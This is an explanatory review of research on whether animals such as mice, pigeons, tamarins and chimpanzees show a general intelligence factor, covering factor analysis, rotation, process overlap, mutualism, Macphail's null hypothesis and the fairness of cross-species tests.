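In *The structure of individual differences in heterogeneous stock mice*, Locurto, Fortin and Sullivan (2003) gave 60 mice a varied battery of tasks and didn't find a general factor. Their cognitive measures did not all load in the same direction, and they described the results with three separate factors. But Galsworthy and colleagues counted 57 correlations between the tasks, of which 46 were positive, 14 of them significantly so, and none of the 11 negative ones was significant. The average correlation was 0.12. If five tasks were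 all correlated at that level, the first factor would account for about 30% of the variance, roughly midway between Matzel's 38% and the 20% expected from unrelated tasks. The two studies therefore reached opposite conclusions from data that differ in degree.

The pattern is similarly weak in monkeys. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. The tasks included reaching around a transparent barrier, telling quantities apart and extracting food from a puzzle. Every task had a positive loading on a general factor, ranging from 0.25 to 0.54. In a model with one general factor, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings, so these loadings imply correlations between about 0.06 and 0.24. The tasks with low loadings included grabbing a swinging raisin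 and exploring a box, which Banerjee and colleagues consider the least clearly cognitive of the set. The box task has no correct answer, since there is no correct amount of time for a monkey to spend in one corner.

Whether to include a doubtful task can decide the result, as recent work on pigeons illustrates. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, tested 22 birds on four touchscreen tasks:

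- learning which picture of food goes with which picture of an animal;
- adjusting when the experimenter switches the colour that earns a reward;
- remembering a colour for up to eight seconds;
- pecking a circle as soon as it lights up, as a test of reaction time.

The memory task produced two scores, making five measures in all. Analysis of all five gave two components, which accounted for 36% and 32% of the variance, and the measures did not all load positively on either one. Birds that scored better on one memory measure tended to be slower to peck. When Flaim and Blaisdell left out reaction time, the other four measures all loaded positively on a first component that accounted for 44 to 45% of the variance. However, the picture task loaded only weakly on that component, and a second component remained.

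Flaim and Blaisdell ran the analysis both ways because the pigeon task combined the time taken to decide with the time taken to move. In people, researchers can separate the two, and decision time is more consistently related to *g*. Flaim and Blaisdell conclude that pigeons have something like *g*, but the evidence is weak. Even four unrelated measures would give a share of at least 25%, and they would all load in the same direction one time in eight. Two of the four measures came from the same memory task, and each correlation rested on only 16 to 18 birds. The pigeons were also between 1 and 18 years old, and the older ones had much more experience of experiments. Flaim and Blaisdell call the analysis underpowered and note that all the tasks used the same equipment and the same food reward.

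### From individuals to species

Each of these studies compares members of a single species. Psychologists also want to know whether some species are more capable than others at all kinds of tasks, or whether each is good at what its way of life requires.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) designed the Primate Cognition Test Battery to compare primate species. They gave its 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Ten tasks dealt with the physical world and involved keeping track of hidden objects, comparing quantities, and understanding causes and tools. The other six dealt with the social world and included learning a solution by watching someone else, following a gaze, and working out what a person was trying to do.

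On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were each correct about 68% of the time, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children were correct about 74% of the time, roughly twice as often as either ape species. A single score per species would put the children ahead of the chimpanzees overall and hide the fact that the two groups were level on most of the battery. These group averages don't show whether a chimpanzee that is good at one task tends to be good at others. Later factor analyses of individual chimpanzees' scores have produced conflicting results on that question.

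Psychologists use *g* for a general factor among individuals of the same species and *G* for a general factor among species. The calculation can be the same for both, but for *G* each row in the table of scores is a species instead of an individual animal. A positive correlation between two tasks then means that species that do well on one tend to do well on the other.

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, looked for *G* in decades of published experiments on primates. They grouped species into 24 genera and sorted the experiments into nine kinds of problem, such as using tools, taking detours and remembering where food was after a delay. Within these they identified 30 procedures similar enough to rank the genera fairly. In one, seven chimpanzees and 16 macaques had to work food off a bent wire. The chimpanzees did better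 on every type of wire, so their genus ranked first. In another, Deaner and colleagues left out the squirrel monkeys because most of them hadn't attempted the problem.

Psychologists combine many procedures because a poor score on any one of them has several possible explanations. The animals might be uninterested in the reward, clumsy with the equipment or unable to see the difference between two objects. If the same genera do better on many unrelated problems, explanations specific to one test become less likely. Deaner and colleagues found that genera differed significantly in overall performance and that great apes outperformed the other groups. No genus stood out on one kind of problem beyond what its overall performance predicted.

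The data behind this conclusion were patchy. Macaques appeared in more than 20 of the 30 rankings, but eight of the 24 genera appeared in only one each, which makes a special strength in those genera almost impossible to detect. Later papers also disagree about what the study's figure of 85% measures. Amici and colleagues describe it as the share of variance that a general factor explained, while Banerjee and colleagues describe it as the share of comparisons between two genera whose outcome the overall scores correctly predicted. The latter would be a much less impressive result, because guessing would achieve 50%.

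Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, used published reports of behaviour instead of laboratory tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles from a 75-year period for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food, and took counts of deception from an existing collection. Because researchers write more about some species than others, they corrected the counts for the amount of research on each species. Across 62 species, all ten correlations among the five measures were positive, from 0.51 to 0.74. The first component accounted for just over 65% of the variance, compared with 20% if the five measures were unrelated.

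They then added each species' dietary variety, fruit consumption and group size to the analysis. The five original measures still loaded strongly on the first component, but group size didn't, which counts against the idea that the component just measures social complexity. The scores also rose with brain volume and with performance in captive learning experiments, which suggests that they reflect more than what primatologists tend to report. But a count of reported behaviour is not as direct a measure of ability as a test, because a species that lives where food is easy to reach has little reason to use tools, however capable it may be.

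Amici and colleagues tested for general and specialized differences in the same data. They reanalyzed the scores of 99 animals from seven species (four great apes and three monkeys) on 17 tasks in four domains: inhibition, memory, tracking a reward as cups change places, and choosing the cloth or string that will bring food within reach. Their statistical model separated several sources of variation. One was a species effect, which they treat as *G* and which raises or lowers a species' performance in every domain. Another was a combined effect of species and domain, which captures a species' strengths in particular domains.

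The two effects each explained 17% of the variance. Spider monkeys were the best at choosing the right cloth or string, and orangutans were the best at inhibition. The great apes didn't outperform the monkeys overall. The study contradicts the claim that a general factor is enough to explain the results, though it is sometimes cited as evidence against there being a general factor at all. A model with only a species effect and a model with no species effect both fitted the data badly.

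The remaining 66% was error, partly because each animal got only one or two attempts at some tasks. Averaging over many animals removes much of that noise. When Amici and colleagues used only the rank order of the species averages, the species effect rose to 24% and the domain-specific effect to 32%. The 65% that Reader and colleagues found among species is therefore not comparable with the 17% here or the 38% from Matzel's mice.

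Different experimenters tested different species, and four of the six worked in only one domain, so differences between experimenters might explain some of the apparent specialization. Amici and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the three monkey species that one person had tested. The domain-specific effect was 13%, close to the original figure.

### Why *g* and *G* can come apart

Neither factor implies the other. Suppose, for example, that three species take a memory task and a tool task, and that their average scores are 2, 5 and 8 on both. Each species has four animals. One scores a point above its species' average on both tasks, and one scores a point below on both. The third scores a point above on the memory task and a point below on the tool task, and the fourth does the reverse. The correlation between the tasks is 0 within every species but 1 among the species averages,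 so there is a perfect *G* and no *g*.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the species averages are 2, 5 and 8 on memory but 8, 5 and 2 on tools, and each animal differs from its species' average by the same amount on both. The correlation is then 1 within each species and −1 across the species averages. Someone who knew only how individuals vary within a species would wrongly predict that the species with the best memory was also the best with tools.

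In real animals, *G* could arise without *g* if evolution improved several separate skills in the same lineages. Amici and colleagues suggest that group living might favour both social coordination and reasoning by analogy. Species that live in demanding groups would then do well on both kinds of task, even if the two skills were unrelated within individuals. Conversely, *g* could arise without *G* if healthier animals did better at everything than others of their species, while each species had its own specialities.

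An ability can also be general without contributing to *g*, because correlations reflect only differences between individuals. Sauce and Matzel (2013), in *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, illustrate this with scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans can't because of a mutation we all carry. The mutation is a necessary cause of scurvy, but only diet explains why some people get it and others don't. Similarly, if every tamarin had exactly the same capacity for reasoning and used it in every task, that capacity would contribute nothing to the correlations between tasks among tamarins. It could still distinguish tamarins from species with more or less of it.

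Primates seem to vary more between species than within them. In the study by Amici and colleagues, differences between individuals of the same species accounted for less than 4% of the variance. Using general scores, Banerjee and colleagues correctly predicted 64.5% of comparisons between two tamarins, compared with the 85% they cite for comparisons between genera. They think the tamarin result supports the view that the factor found across genera reflects a real shared ability, but they accept that it is still unclear how that factor relates to the one found among tamarins.

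Studying that relation requires giving the same tasks to many species, with enough animals in each to estimate *g* for each species. *Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species* calculates both factors, but for only two species. The correlation between two species' averages on any two tasks can only be 1 or −1, unless the species tie on a task. The study therefore calculates *G* from the pooled scores of individual lemurs, which mixes differences between the species with differences among their members.

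## Whether a general factor shows a general ability

Two teams of psychologists gave chimpanzees nearly the same tests and disagreed about whether the scores contain a general factor. In *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children*, Herrmann, Hernandez-Lloreda and colleagues (2010) examined which scores varied together among 106 chimpanzees and 105 young children who had taken the Primate Cognition Test Battery, using 15 of its 16 tasks. The chimpanzees' scores required two factors, one for spatial tasks and one for a mixture of physical and social tasks. The children's scores required three, one each for spatial, physical and social tasks. In *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable*, Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 99 captive chimpanzees 13 tasks from a modified version of the battery. They reported a general factor with a heritability of about 0.53,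 meaning that genetic differences accounted for roughly half of the variance in the chimpanzees' general scores.

The first component accounted for only 23.6% of the variance in the chimpanzees' test results, and the genetic part of that component for about 13%, according to Language Log's blog post *When half of a quarter is all, or at least mostly*. Several newspapers nevertheless concluded that genes determine how intelligent a chimpanzee is. The 13 tasks were also only weakly correlated, since a share of 23.6% implies an average correlation of at most 0.17. Still, the factor is probably not due to chance, because unrelated tasks would give a share of about 8%, and the results were stable when the researchers retested 86 of the chimpanzees two years later.

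### Why similar tests gave different answers

The two batteries differed most in their social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues left out tool use, so they had nine physical tasks and six social ones. Hopkins and colleagues kept tool use but dropped a quantity task and two social tasks, one on learning from others and one on working out what a person intends. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)*, a brain-imaging study that used the same scores, lists the nine physical and four social tasks in the Hopkins battery.

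Dropping social tasks strengthens a general factor if those tasks correlate poorly with the rest, and recent work suggests that they do. In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) gave six tasks to 48 apes from four species, in ten sessions over a year and a half, and added the same animals' scores from other experiments. The non-social tasks had substantial positive correlations with one another. The social tasks didn't correlate with the non-social tasks or with one another, so they didn't form a separate social factor. The tests may partly explain this result. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, Bohn notes that researchers have no tools built specifically to assess ape cognition.

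The two chimpanzee analyses also started from different assumptions. Herrmann and colleagues used a confirmatory method, in which researchers decide beforehand which tasks belong together and then check how well that grouping fits the scores. Hopkins and colleagues used an exploratory method, which derives the groups from the correlations between scores, and their groups only partly matched the battery's design. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, a review of the animal evidence, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) prefer the exploratory approach because nobody knows in advance how an animal's mind divides into domains. For example, when an experimenter moves a reward, some psychologists count relearning its location as spatial ability and others as self-control.

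Even within one method, researchers must decide whether to rotate the factors. Rotation replaces the first few components with new ones that account for the same total variance. Researchers choose the new components so that each task loads heavily on one and hardly at all on the others. Suppose that chimpanzees take two spatial tasks and two tasks about causes, that tasks of the same kind correlate at 0.5, and that tasks of different kinds correlate at 0.2. These correlations give the following loadings.

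| Task | First component | Second component | First after rotation | Second after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden food | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Tracking moved cups | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Choosing a tool | 0.69 | −0.52 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Locating food by its rattle | 0.69 | −0.52 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Before rotation, every task loads 0.69 on a general factor, and a second component contrasts the two kinds of task. After rotation, the tasks seem to measure two separate abilities, one spatial and one causal. Both versions account for 75% of the variance and imply the same correlations, so no further statistics on these scores could show which is right.

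The same thing happened with the real chimpanzees. According to Burkart and colleagues, Hopkins's results appeared to contain no general factor after rotation, but the unrotated results contained one, and it passed a check against random data. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a similar pattern in dogs, with one common factor before rotation and two after. Burkart and colleagues recommend leaving factors unrotated in studies of *g*, because rotation is designed to sharpen the differences between them. That is reasonable, but an unrotated analysis tends to produce a general factor whenever the correlations are mostly positive.

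So the 2010 and 2014 studies may differ less in what they found about chimpanzees than in how they describe weak correlations. Amici and colleagues summarise the 2010 result as showing that a single factor was not sufficient, which is compatible with a general factor alongside others. Psychologists have found a general factor in hundreds of sets of human test scores, so its absence among the 105 children may be due more to the test battery than to the children. Some of the battery's tasks barely distinguished one individual from another, and a task that nearly everyone passes, or nearly everyone fails, cannot correlate strongly with other tasks.

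Small samples add to the uncertainty. *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* compares scores on nine tasks that require executive functions, the processes that control attention and behaviour, such as resisting an impulse or keeping something in mind. Most correlations between task scores were positive among the 185 children but not among the 55 chimpanzees. With so few chimpanzees, their correlations could be some way off.

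### Where positive correlations can come from

Even a general factor that appears in every sample could have several causes. The simplest is a shared ability. If every task requires an animal to ignore distractions, animals that are better at this will tend to do better on all the tasks.

Ramus (2017), in *General intelligence is an emerging property, not an evolutionary puzzle*, traces a rival explanation to a 1916 paper by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson. Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even if no ability is common to all the tasks, as long as each task depends on several processes and shares some of them with other tasks. Suppose that six processes, A to F, each work well in half of all ravens, independently of one another. A raven's score on a task is the number of that task's processes that work well in that raven.

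| Task | Processes the task depends on |
|---|---|
| Maze | A, B, C |
| Remembering food | A, D, E |
| Using a tool | B, D, F |
| Comparing quantities | C, E, F |

Any two tasks share exactly one of their three processes, so every correlation is 1/3. The first component explains (1 + 3 × 1/3) / 4, or 50%, of the variance, and all four tasks have a loading of 0.71. No process contributes to more than two of the four tasks, though many researchers would take these results as strong evidence of general ability. A raven's general score is a count of how many of its six processes work well.

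Training the ravens or giving them a new task shows how this differs from a shared ability. Training that improves process A raises scores on only the maze and the memory task, whereas improving a shared ability would raise scores on all four tasks. If a fifth task depends on three new processes, the ravens' general scores don't predict how well they will do on it. AI researchers similarly disagree about what the common factor in benchmark scores represents.

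Process overlap theory is a modern version of Thomson's idea. *The evolution of fluid intelligence meets formative g* (Kovacs and Conway, 2017) proposes that some processes are much more widely used than others. Many tasks require control of attention, while other processes serve only verbal tasks or only spatial ones. On this view, the general factor results from the overlap and doesn't cause anything. The paper compares it to socioeconomic status, which summarises a person's income and education but doesn't produce them.

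In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, in which abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A young ape with a slightly better memory might remember which ways of opening a fruit have failed, and so get better at opening fruit. This gives it more time to explore and more to remember. By adulthood the two abilities are correlated, although neither is general and they had no common cause. If mutualism is right, correlations should be weak in infancy and strengthen with age. Burkart and colleagues are willing to count abilities linked in this way as a form of general intelligence. They suggest that species with larger brains, which take longer to mature, have more time for such effects to build up.

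Associative learning, the gradual linking of a cue or action with a reward, is a more modest kind of shared ability. Most laboratory tasks for animals involve it, whatever they are supposed to measure. According to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, differences in associative learning could produce *g* without any truly general ability. Whether that counts against generality depends on the definition. Associative learning is domain-general, but it is not reasoning, and it may not help much with a problem an animal has to solve at the first attempt.

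The remaining explanations involve the general condition of the body or brain. In *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, Arden and Zietsch (2017) observe that random changes to a complex system usually make it work worse. A mutation that affects several mental abilities will therefore tend to harm all of them. Animals with more harmful mutations will do worse on most tasks, so scores on different tasks will correlate positively even if each ability has its own machinery. Arden and Zietsch predict that researchers will find a general factor in most animal species, whether or not those species have a general ability.

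In an early rat study, general scores in one group correlated with brain weight, which varied because the researcher had exposed rats before birth to a chemical that stunts brain growth. Burkart and colleagues list this correlation among the evidence for *g*, but damage to the whole brain could lower scores on every task even if the tasks had no ability in common.

Natural differences in brain size probably explain less. Matzel and Sauce (2017), in *Evolution, brain size, and variations in intelligence*, estimate that brain size accounts for about 8% of the variance in human intelligence. They add that intelligence may instead influence brain size, since more intelligent individuals explore more and a stimulating environment promotes brain growth.

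Genetic evidence has not distinguished between these explanations. Hopkins and colleagues found that some of the same genetic differences may affect several of the chimpanzees' abilities. Lee and Chabris argue in *Genomic data can illuminate the architecture and evolution of cognitive abilities* (2017) that such findings can rule out statistical artefacts, because they point to a common biological basis. But Arden and Zietsch also expect a common biological basis. A gene might improve a general ability that serves both memory and tool use, or it might affect nerve cells in a separate system for each.

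### Tests that go beyond the correlations

Burkart and colleagues accept that a general factor alone doesn't establish general intelligence, which they define as reasoning ability and flexible behaviour. They think the evidence as a whole favours a mixture of general abilities and specialised skills in both rodents and primates. As precautions, they suggest testing many animals on varied tasks, repeating the study on new animals, and measuring fear and motivation separately. They also propose further tests of whether the factor reflects intelligence, and the table shows which of the main ones researchers had tried by 2017.

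| Question | Tried in rodents? | Tried in primates? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the factor correlate with separately measured executive functions? | Yes | Only between species |
| Does training executive functions raise general scores? | Yes | No |
| Do general scores predict success on very hard problems? | Yes | No |
| Do they predict whether an animal can transfer a solution to another domain? | No | No |
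| Do they predict success in real life? | No | No |

Most of the rodent work comes from Matzel's laboratory. The researchers took 21 other measurements on 43 mice, including running speed, balance, grip strength and responses to stress, to find out whether some mice did better simply because they were bolder or fitter. General scores were largely unrelated to physical abilities or fear, but mice with higher scores explored more, which might have helped them learn. However, anti-anxiety drugs made mice explore more without improving their learning.

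General scores were more closely related to attention. Matzel's group adapted the Stroop test, in which people see the name of one colour printed in another and have to name the ink colour. Their mice had to follow either a smell or a visual cue while the other cue pointed to the wrong choice. Of the memory and attention measures, this kind of selective attention correlated most strongly with general scores. The number of things a mouse could remember came next, and how long it could remember them correlated only weakly.

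The same laboratory tested reasoning in 26 mice. In one task, a mouse had to infer what an unfamiliar item stood for by ruling out the items it already knew. In another, it had to find an efficient way to search a complex maze. Mice with higher general scores did better on both. This result is more informative than another simple learning task would be, because it links the factor to the abilities in Burkart and colleagues' definition. However, the strength of the relation is uncertain, because with only 26 animals a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant.

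Training experiments come closer to showing a cause. Light and colleagues trained some of 29 mice on tasks that placed heavy demands on working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a short time. The training raised the animals' general scores. Training that required less selective attention had a smaller benefit. In a separate experiment on 26 mice, working-memory training prevented some of the decline in learning and attention that normally comes with age.

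These results are hard to explain by harmful mutations alone, because training does not remove mutations. They fit the idea that one process, probably control of attention, contributes to all the tasks. They fit process overlap theory about as well, because attention has a role in many tasks under that theory too. The two theories differ on whether attention is the main source of the correlations or just the most common of many shared processes, and the training studies don't show which is right.

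Researchers also disagree about whether training one mental ability improves distantly related ones in people. Arslan, von Borell and colleagues (2017), in *Negative results are needed to show the specific value of a cultural explanation for g*, cite a review that found no convincing evidence that it does. They argue that if training attention or working memory doesn't raise general scores, there is a much weaker case that those abilities cause the positive manifold (the positive correlations among scores on different mental tests).

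Between species, the main evidence for a general ability is a link between *G* and self-control. Burkart and colleagues compared the primate rankings from Deaner and colleagues' study with scores from separate experiments in which animals had to resist an obvious but mistaken action. Across about a dozen species, self-control scores accounted for around 66% of the variance in *G*. Burkart and colleagues think this is hard to explain if species differ only in specialised skills, because each species should then excel at different things. Ramus replies that even specialised skills depend on the same genes and nerve cells, so several skills should change together when two species diverge genetically.

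### Learned skills that look like built-in modules

Failure to find a general factor is also ambiguous. Psychologists often contrast general ability with modules, mental mechanisms that each deal with one kind of problem. A module in the strict sense works quickly and automatically, develops reliably without teaching, and uses little or no information from the rest of the mind. A young cat's tendency to pounce on small moving objects is an example.

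Practice can give a learned skill many of the same features. Someone who has solved thousands of algebraic equations recognises the next step without effort, although humans did not evolve a module for algebra. Burkart and colleagues call such skills secondary modules. In their example, chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. Speed and ease of performance therefore can't show whether a skill is innate or the product of a general capacity to learn.

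Secondary modules can also keep factor analysis from detecting a general ability. Ten apes might be equally good at learning, but five grow up among tool users and five among people who point at things. The first five will do well at using tools and badly at following a pointing finger, and the second five will do the reverse. The two scores will be negatively correlated, even though every ape acquired its skill through the same general ability. Studies of laboratory mice largely avoid this problem because the mice grow up in nearly identical conditions.

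For this reason, Burkart and colleagues advise researchers to leave out tool use and pointing and to use simpler tasks, such as comparing quantities. This advice doesn't resolve the disagreement about chimpanzees. Hopkins and colleagues found a general factor in a battery that included tool use, while Herrmann and colleagues found none in a battery without it. Both batteries included pointing. Raising animals with foster parents from another population or species is a more direct way to identify secondary modules. If the animals acquire their foster family's skills, those skills can't be innate.

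The argument makes general ability difficult to rule out. Researchers can take positive correlations as evidence for it and attribute weak ones to different upbringings or small samples. Burkart and colleagues say that a small study can support a general factor but that its failure to find one means little. Arslan and colleagues object that Burkart's review names no species in which researchers looked for a general factor with enough animals and good methods and failed to find it. Without such a case, it is hard to know whether the method can tell animals with general ability from animals without it.

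### How much the factor can predict

Burkart and colleagues' article was published with responses from other researchers, many of whom questioned whether a general factor in test scores shows a general mental ability. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". They argue that Burkart and colleagues confuse how a mental process works with how scores vary among individuals. Kovacs and Conway accept that animals may have a general ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but they think this ability is different from the general factor. The factor depends on which tasks are in the test battery, so it may not represent the same thing in mice as in people, whose tests include a good deal of vocabulary and reading.

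Others doubt that the signs of general intelligence vary together. *Domains of generality* (Buskell and Halina, 2017) cites research on grackles and New Caledonian crows in which flexible behaviour was unrelated to problem-solving ability, inventiveness or brain size. If flexibility and problem solving can vary separately, a test that finds one isn't evidence of the other.

Even if the factor exists, it may be weak. Poirier and colleagues, in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between mental abilities from animal studies. They found an average of 0.185, slightly below the 0.22 among Matzel's mice, and regard it as relatively weak support for general intelligence. They recommend analysing the abilities together without first merging them into a single score, because merging can hide genetic links between particular abilities.

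Locurto (2017), in *G and g*, notes that people's general scores on intelligence tests predict their school results, jobs and health, none of which are part of the test. Animal tests lack this advantage. In mice, researchers have mostly shown that general scores predict performance on more laboratory tasks. The few attempts to predict success in the wild have produced mixed results. Of two small studies of bowerbirds, one found that males with higher general scores had more success in mating, and the other found no relation, although its general factor accounted for more of the variance. In the wild bird study that raised the problem of associative learning, birds with higher general performance tended to have fewer young that left the nest. Burkart and colleagues had warned that this could happen, because an animal that puts energy into intelligence may have less for other activities. But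 if general intelligence is compatible with both success and failure in the wild, reproductive success is a poor test of it.

Transfer between domains would be a better test. An experimenter would teach an animal to solve a problem in one domain, then see whether it applied the solution in another. Burkart and colleagues propose comparing transfer with general scores, which requires many animals, but transfer can also be informative in a single animal. In *"Birdbrains" should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g*, Pepperberg (2017) recalls teaching a grey parrot to say "none" when two objects had no feature in common, or none that differed. Without further training, the parrot used the word when two objects were the same size, and later when asked about a quantity that was missing from a collection. One parrot can't produce a correlation or a general factor, but its use of the word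 is direct evidence that it could apply what it had learned beyond the original task. This is closer to what a regulator needs to know about an individual AI model.

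## Whether one set of tests can be fair to different kinds of mind

Pepperberg's grey parrot could show transfer only by answering correctly. A wrong answer would have been much harder to interpret, because the bird might have lost interest or feared a new object. Psychologists call such influences contextual variables. They change a score without changing the ability the test is supposed to measure. They cause the most trouble in comparisons between species, because equipment that suits one animal's senses and body may not suit another's.

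*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), a review of research on birds, reports that New Caledonian crows did badly at a test of self-control in which a person moves food from its usual hiding place to another while the bird watches. After being trained to follow human hands, the crows did about as well as great apes. Apes had a similar difficulty with a tube containing food and a trap. They learned much faster once they could use a tool to pull the food towards themselves instead of pushing it away.

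A high score can also mislead, because an animal may have found an easier way to get the reward. In a matching task, a pigeon sees a sample image and has to peck whichever of two other images is the same. It might grasp the idea of sameness, but with only two images it can also memorise the correct peck for each of four arrangements, since either image can be the sample and the match can be on the left or the right. Experimenters can tell the two methods apart by switching to new images, where the memorised responses are useless.

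The images have to be new from the pigeon's point of view. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe an experiment in which pigeons learned to match red and green and then did reasonably well with yellow and blue. But pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so the birds may have responded to the new colors as they had to the old ones.

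Early studies found little good evidence that pigeons could match new images, although chimpanzees and monkeys could. This was partly because of how the pigeons were trained. In one experiment, pigeons had to peck the sample 20 times before the two choices appeared, which encouraged them to treat it as the image to match, and they then succeeded with new images. In a later experiment, 20 pecks were not enough for pigeons trained with two images, but those trained with three succeeded. Three images give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 arrangements, which are harder to memorise than the arrangements of two. After these changes, the pigeons' results were indistinguishable from those of monkeys, which had needed only one response to the sample and two training images.

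### Macphail's argument

Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, argued that psychologists should not infer that species differ in intelligence until they have ruled out contextual variables, such as differences in senses, bodies and appetites. Species clearly differ in these ways, whereas a difference in intelligence is what the experiment is meant to test for. If one species solves a problem and another fails, the known differences are therefore the first place to look for an explanation.

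Nobody can make a goldfish and a rat equally hungry, because there is no common scale of hunger. Macphail adopted the psychologist Jeff Bitterman's solution, which was to vary each factor separately. An experimenter would test the unsuccessful species when it was slightly, moderately and very hungry. If it failed every time, while the other species succeeded across a similarly wide range, hunger would be unlikely to explain the difference. The experimenter would then do the same for reward size, the type of response and anything else that might matter.

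Macphail surveyed the experiments on vertebrates and found no claimed difference that met this standard. He concluded that psychologists should accept the null hypothesis that nonhuman vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, in kind or in degree. He attributed humans' advantage over other vertebrates to language.

One of his examples concerns disappointment. When experimenters cut rats' reward for running from 256 food pellets to 16, the rats became slower than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish that went from 40 worms to 4 did not slow down. Bitterman took this as evidence that rats form expectations and fish do not. But his later work showed that goldfish can associate one stimulus with another, the ability he had thought they lacked. Rats don't always show the effect either. When experimenters weaken a sugar solution at the end of a runway, the effect appears in the rats'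 drinking but not in their running speed.

Similarly, researchers reported in 1981 that pigeons were worse than rats at collecting food from a maze with several arms. Four years later, another team made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and its pigeons did as well as the rats in the earlier study.

### Whether anyone can finish the job

An experimenter can vary hunger, lighting and reward, but a critic can always suggest another variable. Bitterman worried about this in 1965, and Colombo and Scarf quote Macphail's own admission that "There is no finite catalogue of potentially relevant contextual variables". If psychologists must exclude every variable before they infer a difference, no experiment could refute the null hypothesis.

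Macphail's standard also depends on a published record of repeated failures. In *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, Thomas calls this unfair because journals seldom publish failures. One of his own papers reporting a failure had recently been rejected. In that study, rats had to pick the odd one out in 300 problems, with five attempts at each. Early in training, they began to do better than chance on the second attempt, but never on the first.

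Both attempts used the same equipment, senses and reward. The rats could evidently tell the objects apart and wanted the food, or they would have failed on the second attempt too. They had learned to work out quickly which object earned food in each new problem, but not to look for the odd one. A researcher can therefore rule out many contextual variables at once by pairing a hard task with an easier one that makes the same demands on the body and senses.

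The review of bird research recommends baseline tests for the same reason, and says that trying every variation is often impossible. It cites several mammals that can find food they have watched being moved but lose track of it when it is moved inside a container. Great apes and some parrots and crows can do both. This difference between species is good evidence against Macphail's strict claim, though a baseline rules out only some of the other explanations. The harder task might also require longer attention, for example.

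Colombo and Scarf take a position between the two. They accept Macphail's view that nonhuman species don't differ in kind, but argue that species differ in how much an experimenter has to adjust the conditions before an ability appears. On this view, the 20 pecks and the third image are part of the result, because pigeons can learn to match but need more help than monkeys do.

### Apes in cages, children in laboratories

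Comparisons between apes and people are harder still, because the two groups differ in upbringing as well as species. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) examined nine studies that credited children with better social understanding than apes. In every study, the conditions for apes and children differed in at least four of the following five respects. The examples of procedure and age come from one of these studies, by van der Goot and colleagues.

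| Condition | Apes | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Place | In cages, behind bars or mesh | Not in cages |
| Experience | Mostly institutions, with little exposure to human gestures | Families that point at things and show them every day |
| Recruitment | Whichever captive apes were available | Mostly through advertisements |
| Procedure | Food 6 metres away | Toys less than 2 metres away |
| Age | 9 to 35 years | 1 year |

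In van der Goot's study, about half the children pointed to a toy from where they were, but none of the apes gestured towards the food until they had moved as close to it as possible. The researchers inferred that only humans can rely on a shared understanding of the situation. Leavens and colleagues had observed 166 chimpanzees with food at about the distance used for the children, and roughly half of them gestured without moving closer.

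Another of the nine studies included two apes that had grown up among people. They followed a pointing finger to hidden objects about as well as the children did, but the study averaged their scores with those of six apes that had not grown up this way. Two animals are too few to establish what apes in general could learn, but they do show that an average for a species can hide the effect of upbringing.

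Researchers on the other side have responded to some of the counterexamples. Carpenter and Call argue that there is no unequivocal evidence that apes gesture purely to share interest in something, and their group treats reports of such gestures as misclassified. Leavens and colleagues reply that there is no such evidence for infants either, because infants are too young to explain what they meant. According to *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, the primatologist Christophe Boesch had complained that research on culture had a similar double standard, with scientists requiring proof of special learning mechanisms in apes but taking them for granted in people.

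The strongest evidence for a real difference may be that chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tasks of the Primate Cognition Test Battery, also one of the nine studies. If living in cages had lowered all of the chimpanzees' scores, they should have done worse than the children on the physical tasks too. But this doesn't rule out an effect of experience, because growing up among people who point would help mainly with the social tasks. Leavens and colleagues accept that a fair study might still find a difference between the species, but they object that these nine cannot separate the effects of evolution from those of upbringing.

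### Whether an animal gets the same score twice

An animal's scores can vary a lot from one test to the next, even under the same conditions. Researchers measure this with repeatability, the share of the total variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between individuals. A repeatability of 1 means each animal gets the same score every time, and 0 means an animal's first score doesn't help predict its second.

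*The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, 2018) combined 44 studies of 25 species, from snails and bees to humans. When animals took the same task again, average repeatability was 0.15 to 0.28, depending on whether the analysis allowed for factors such as test order, age and sex. When they took a different version of the task, or another task meant to measure the same ability, it was 0.20 to 0.27. The average for animal personality traits, such as boldness, is 0.37.

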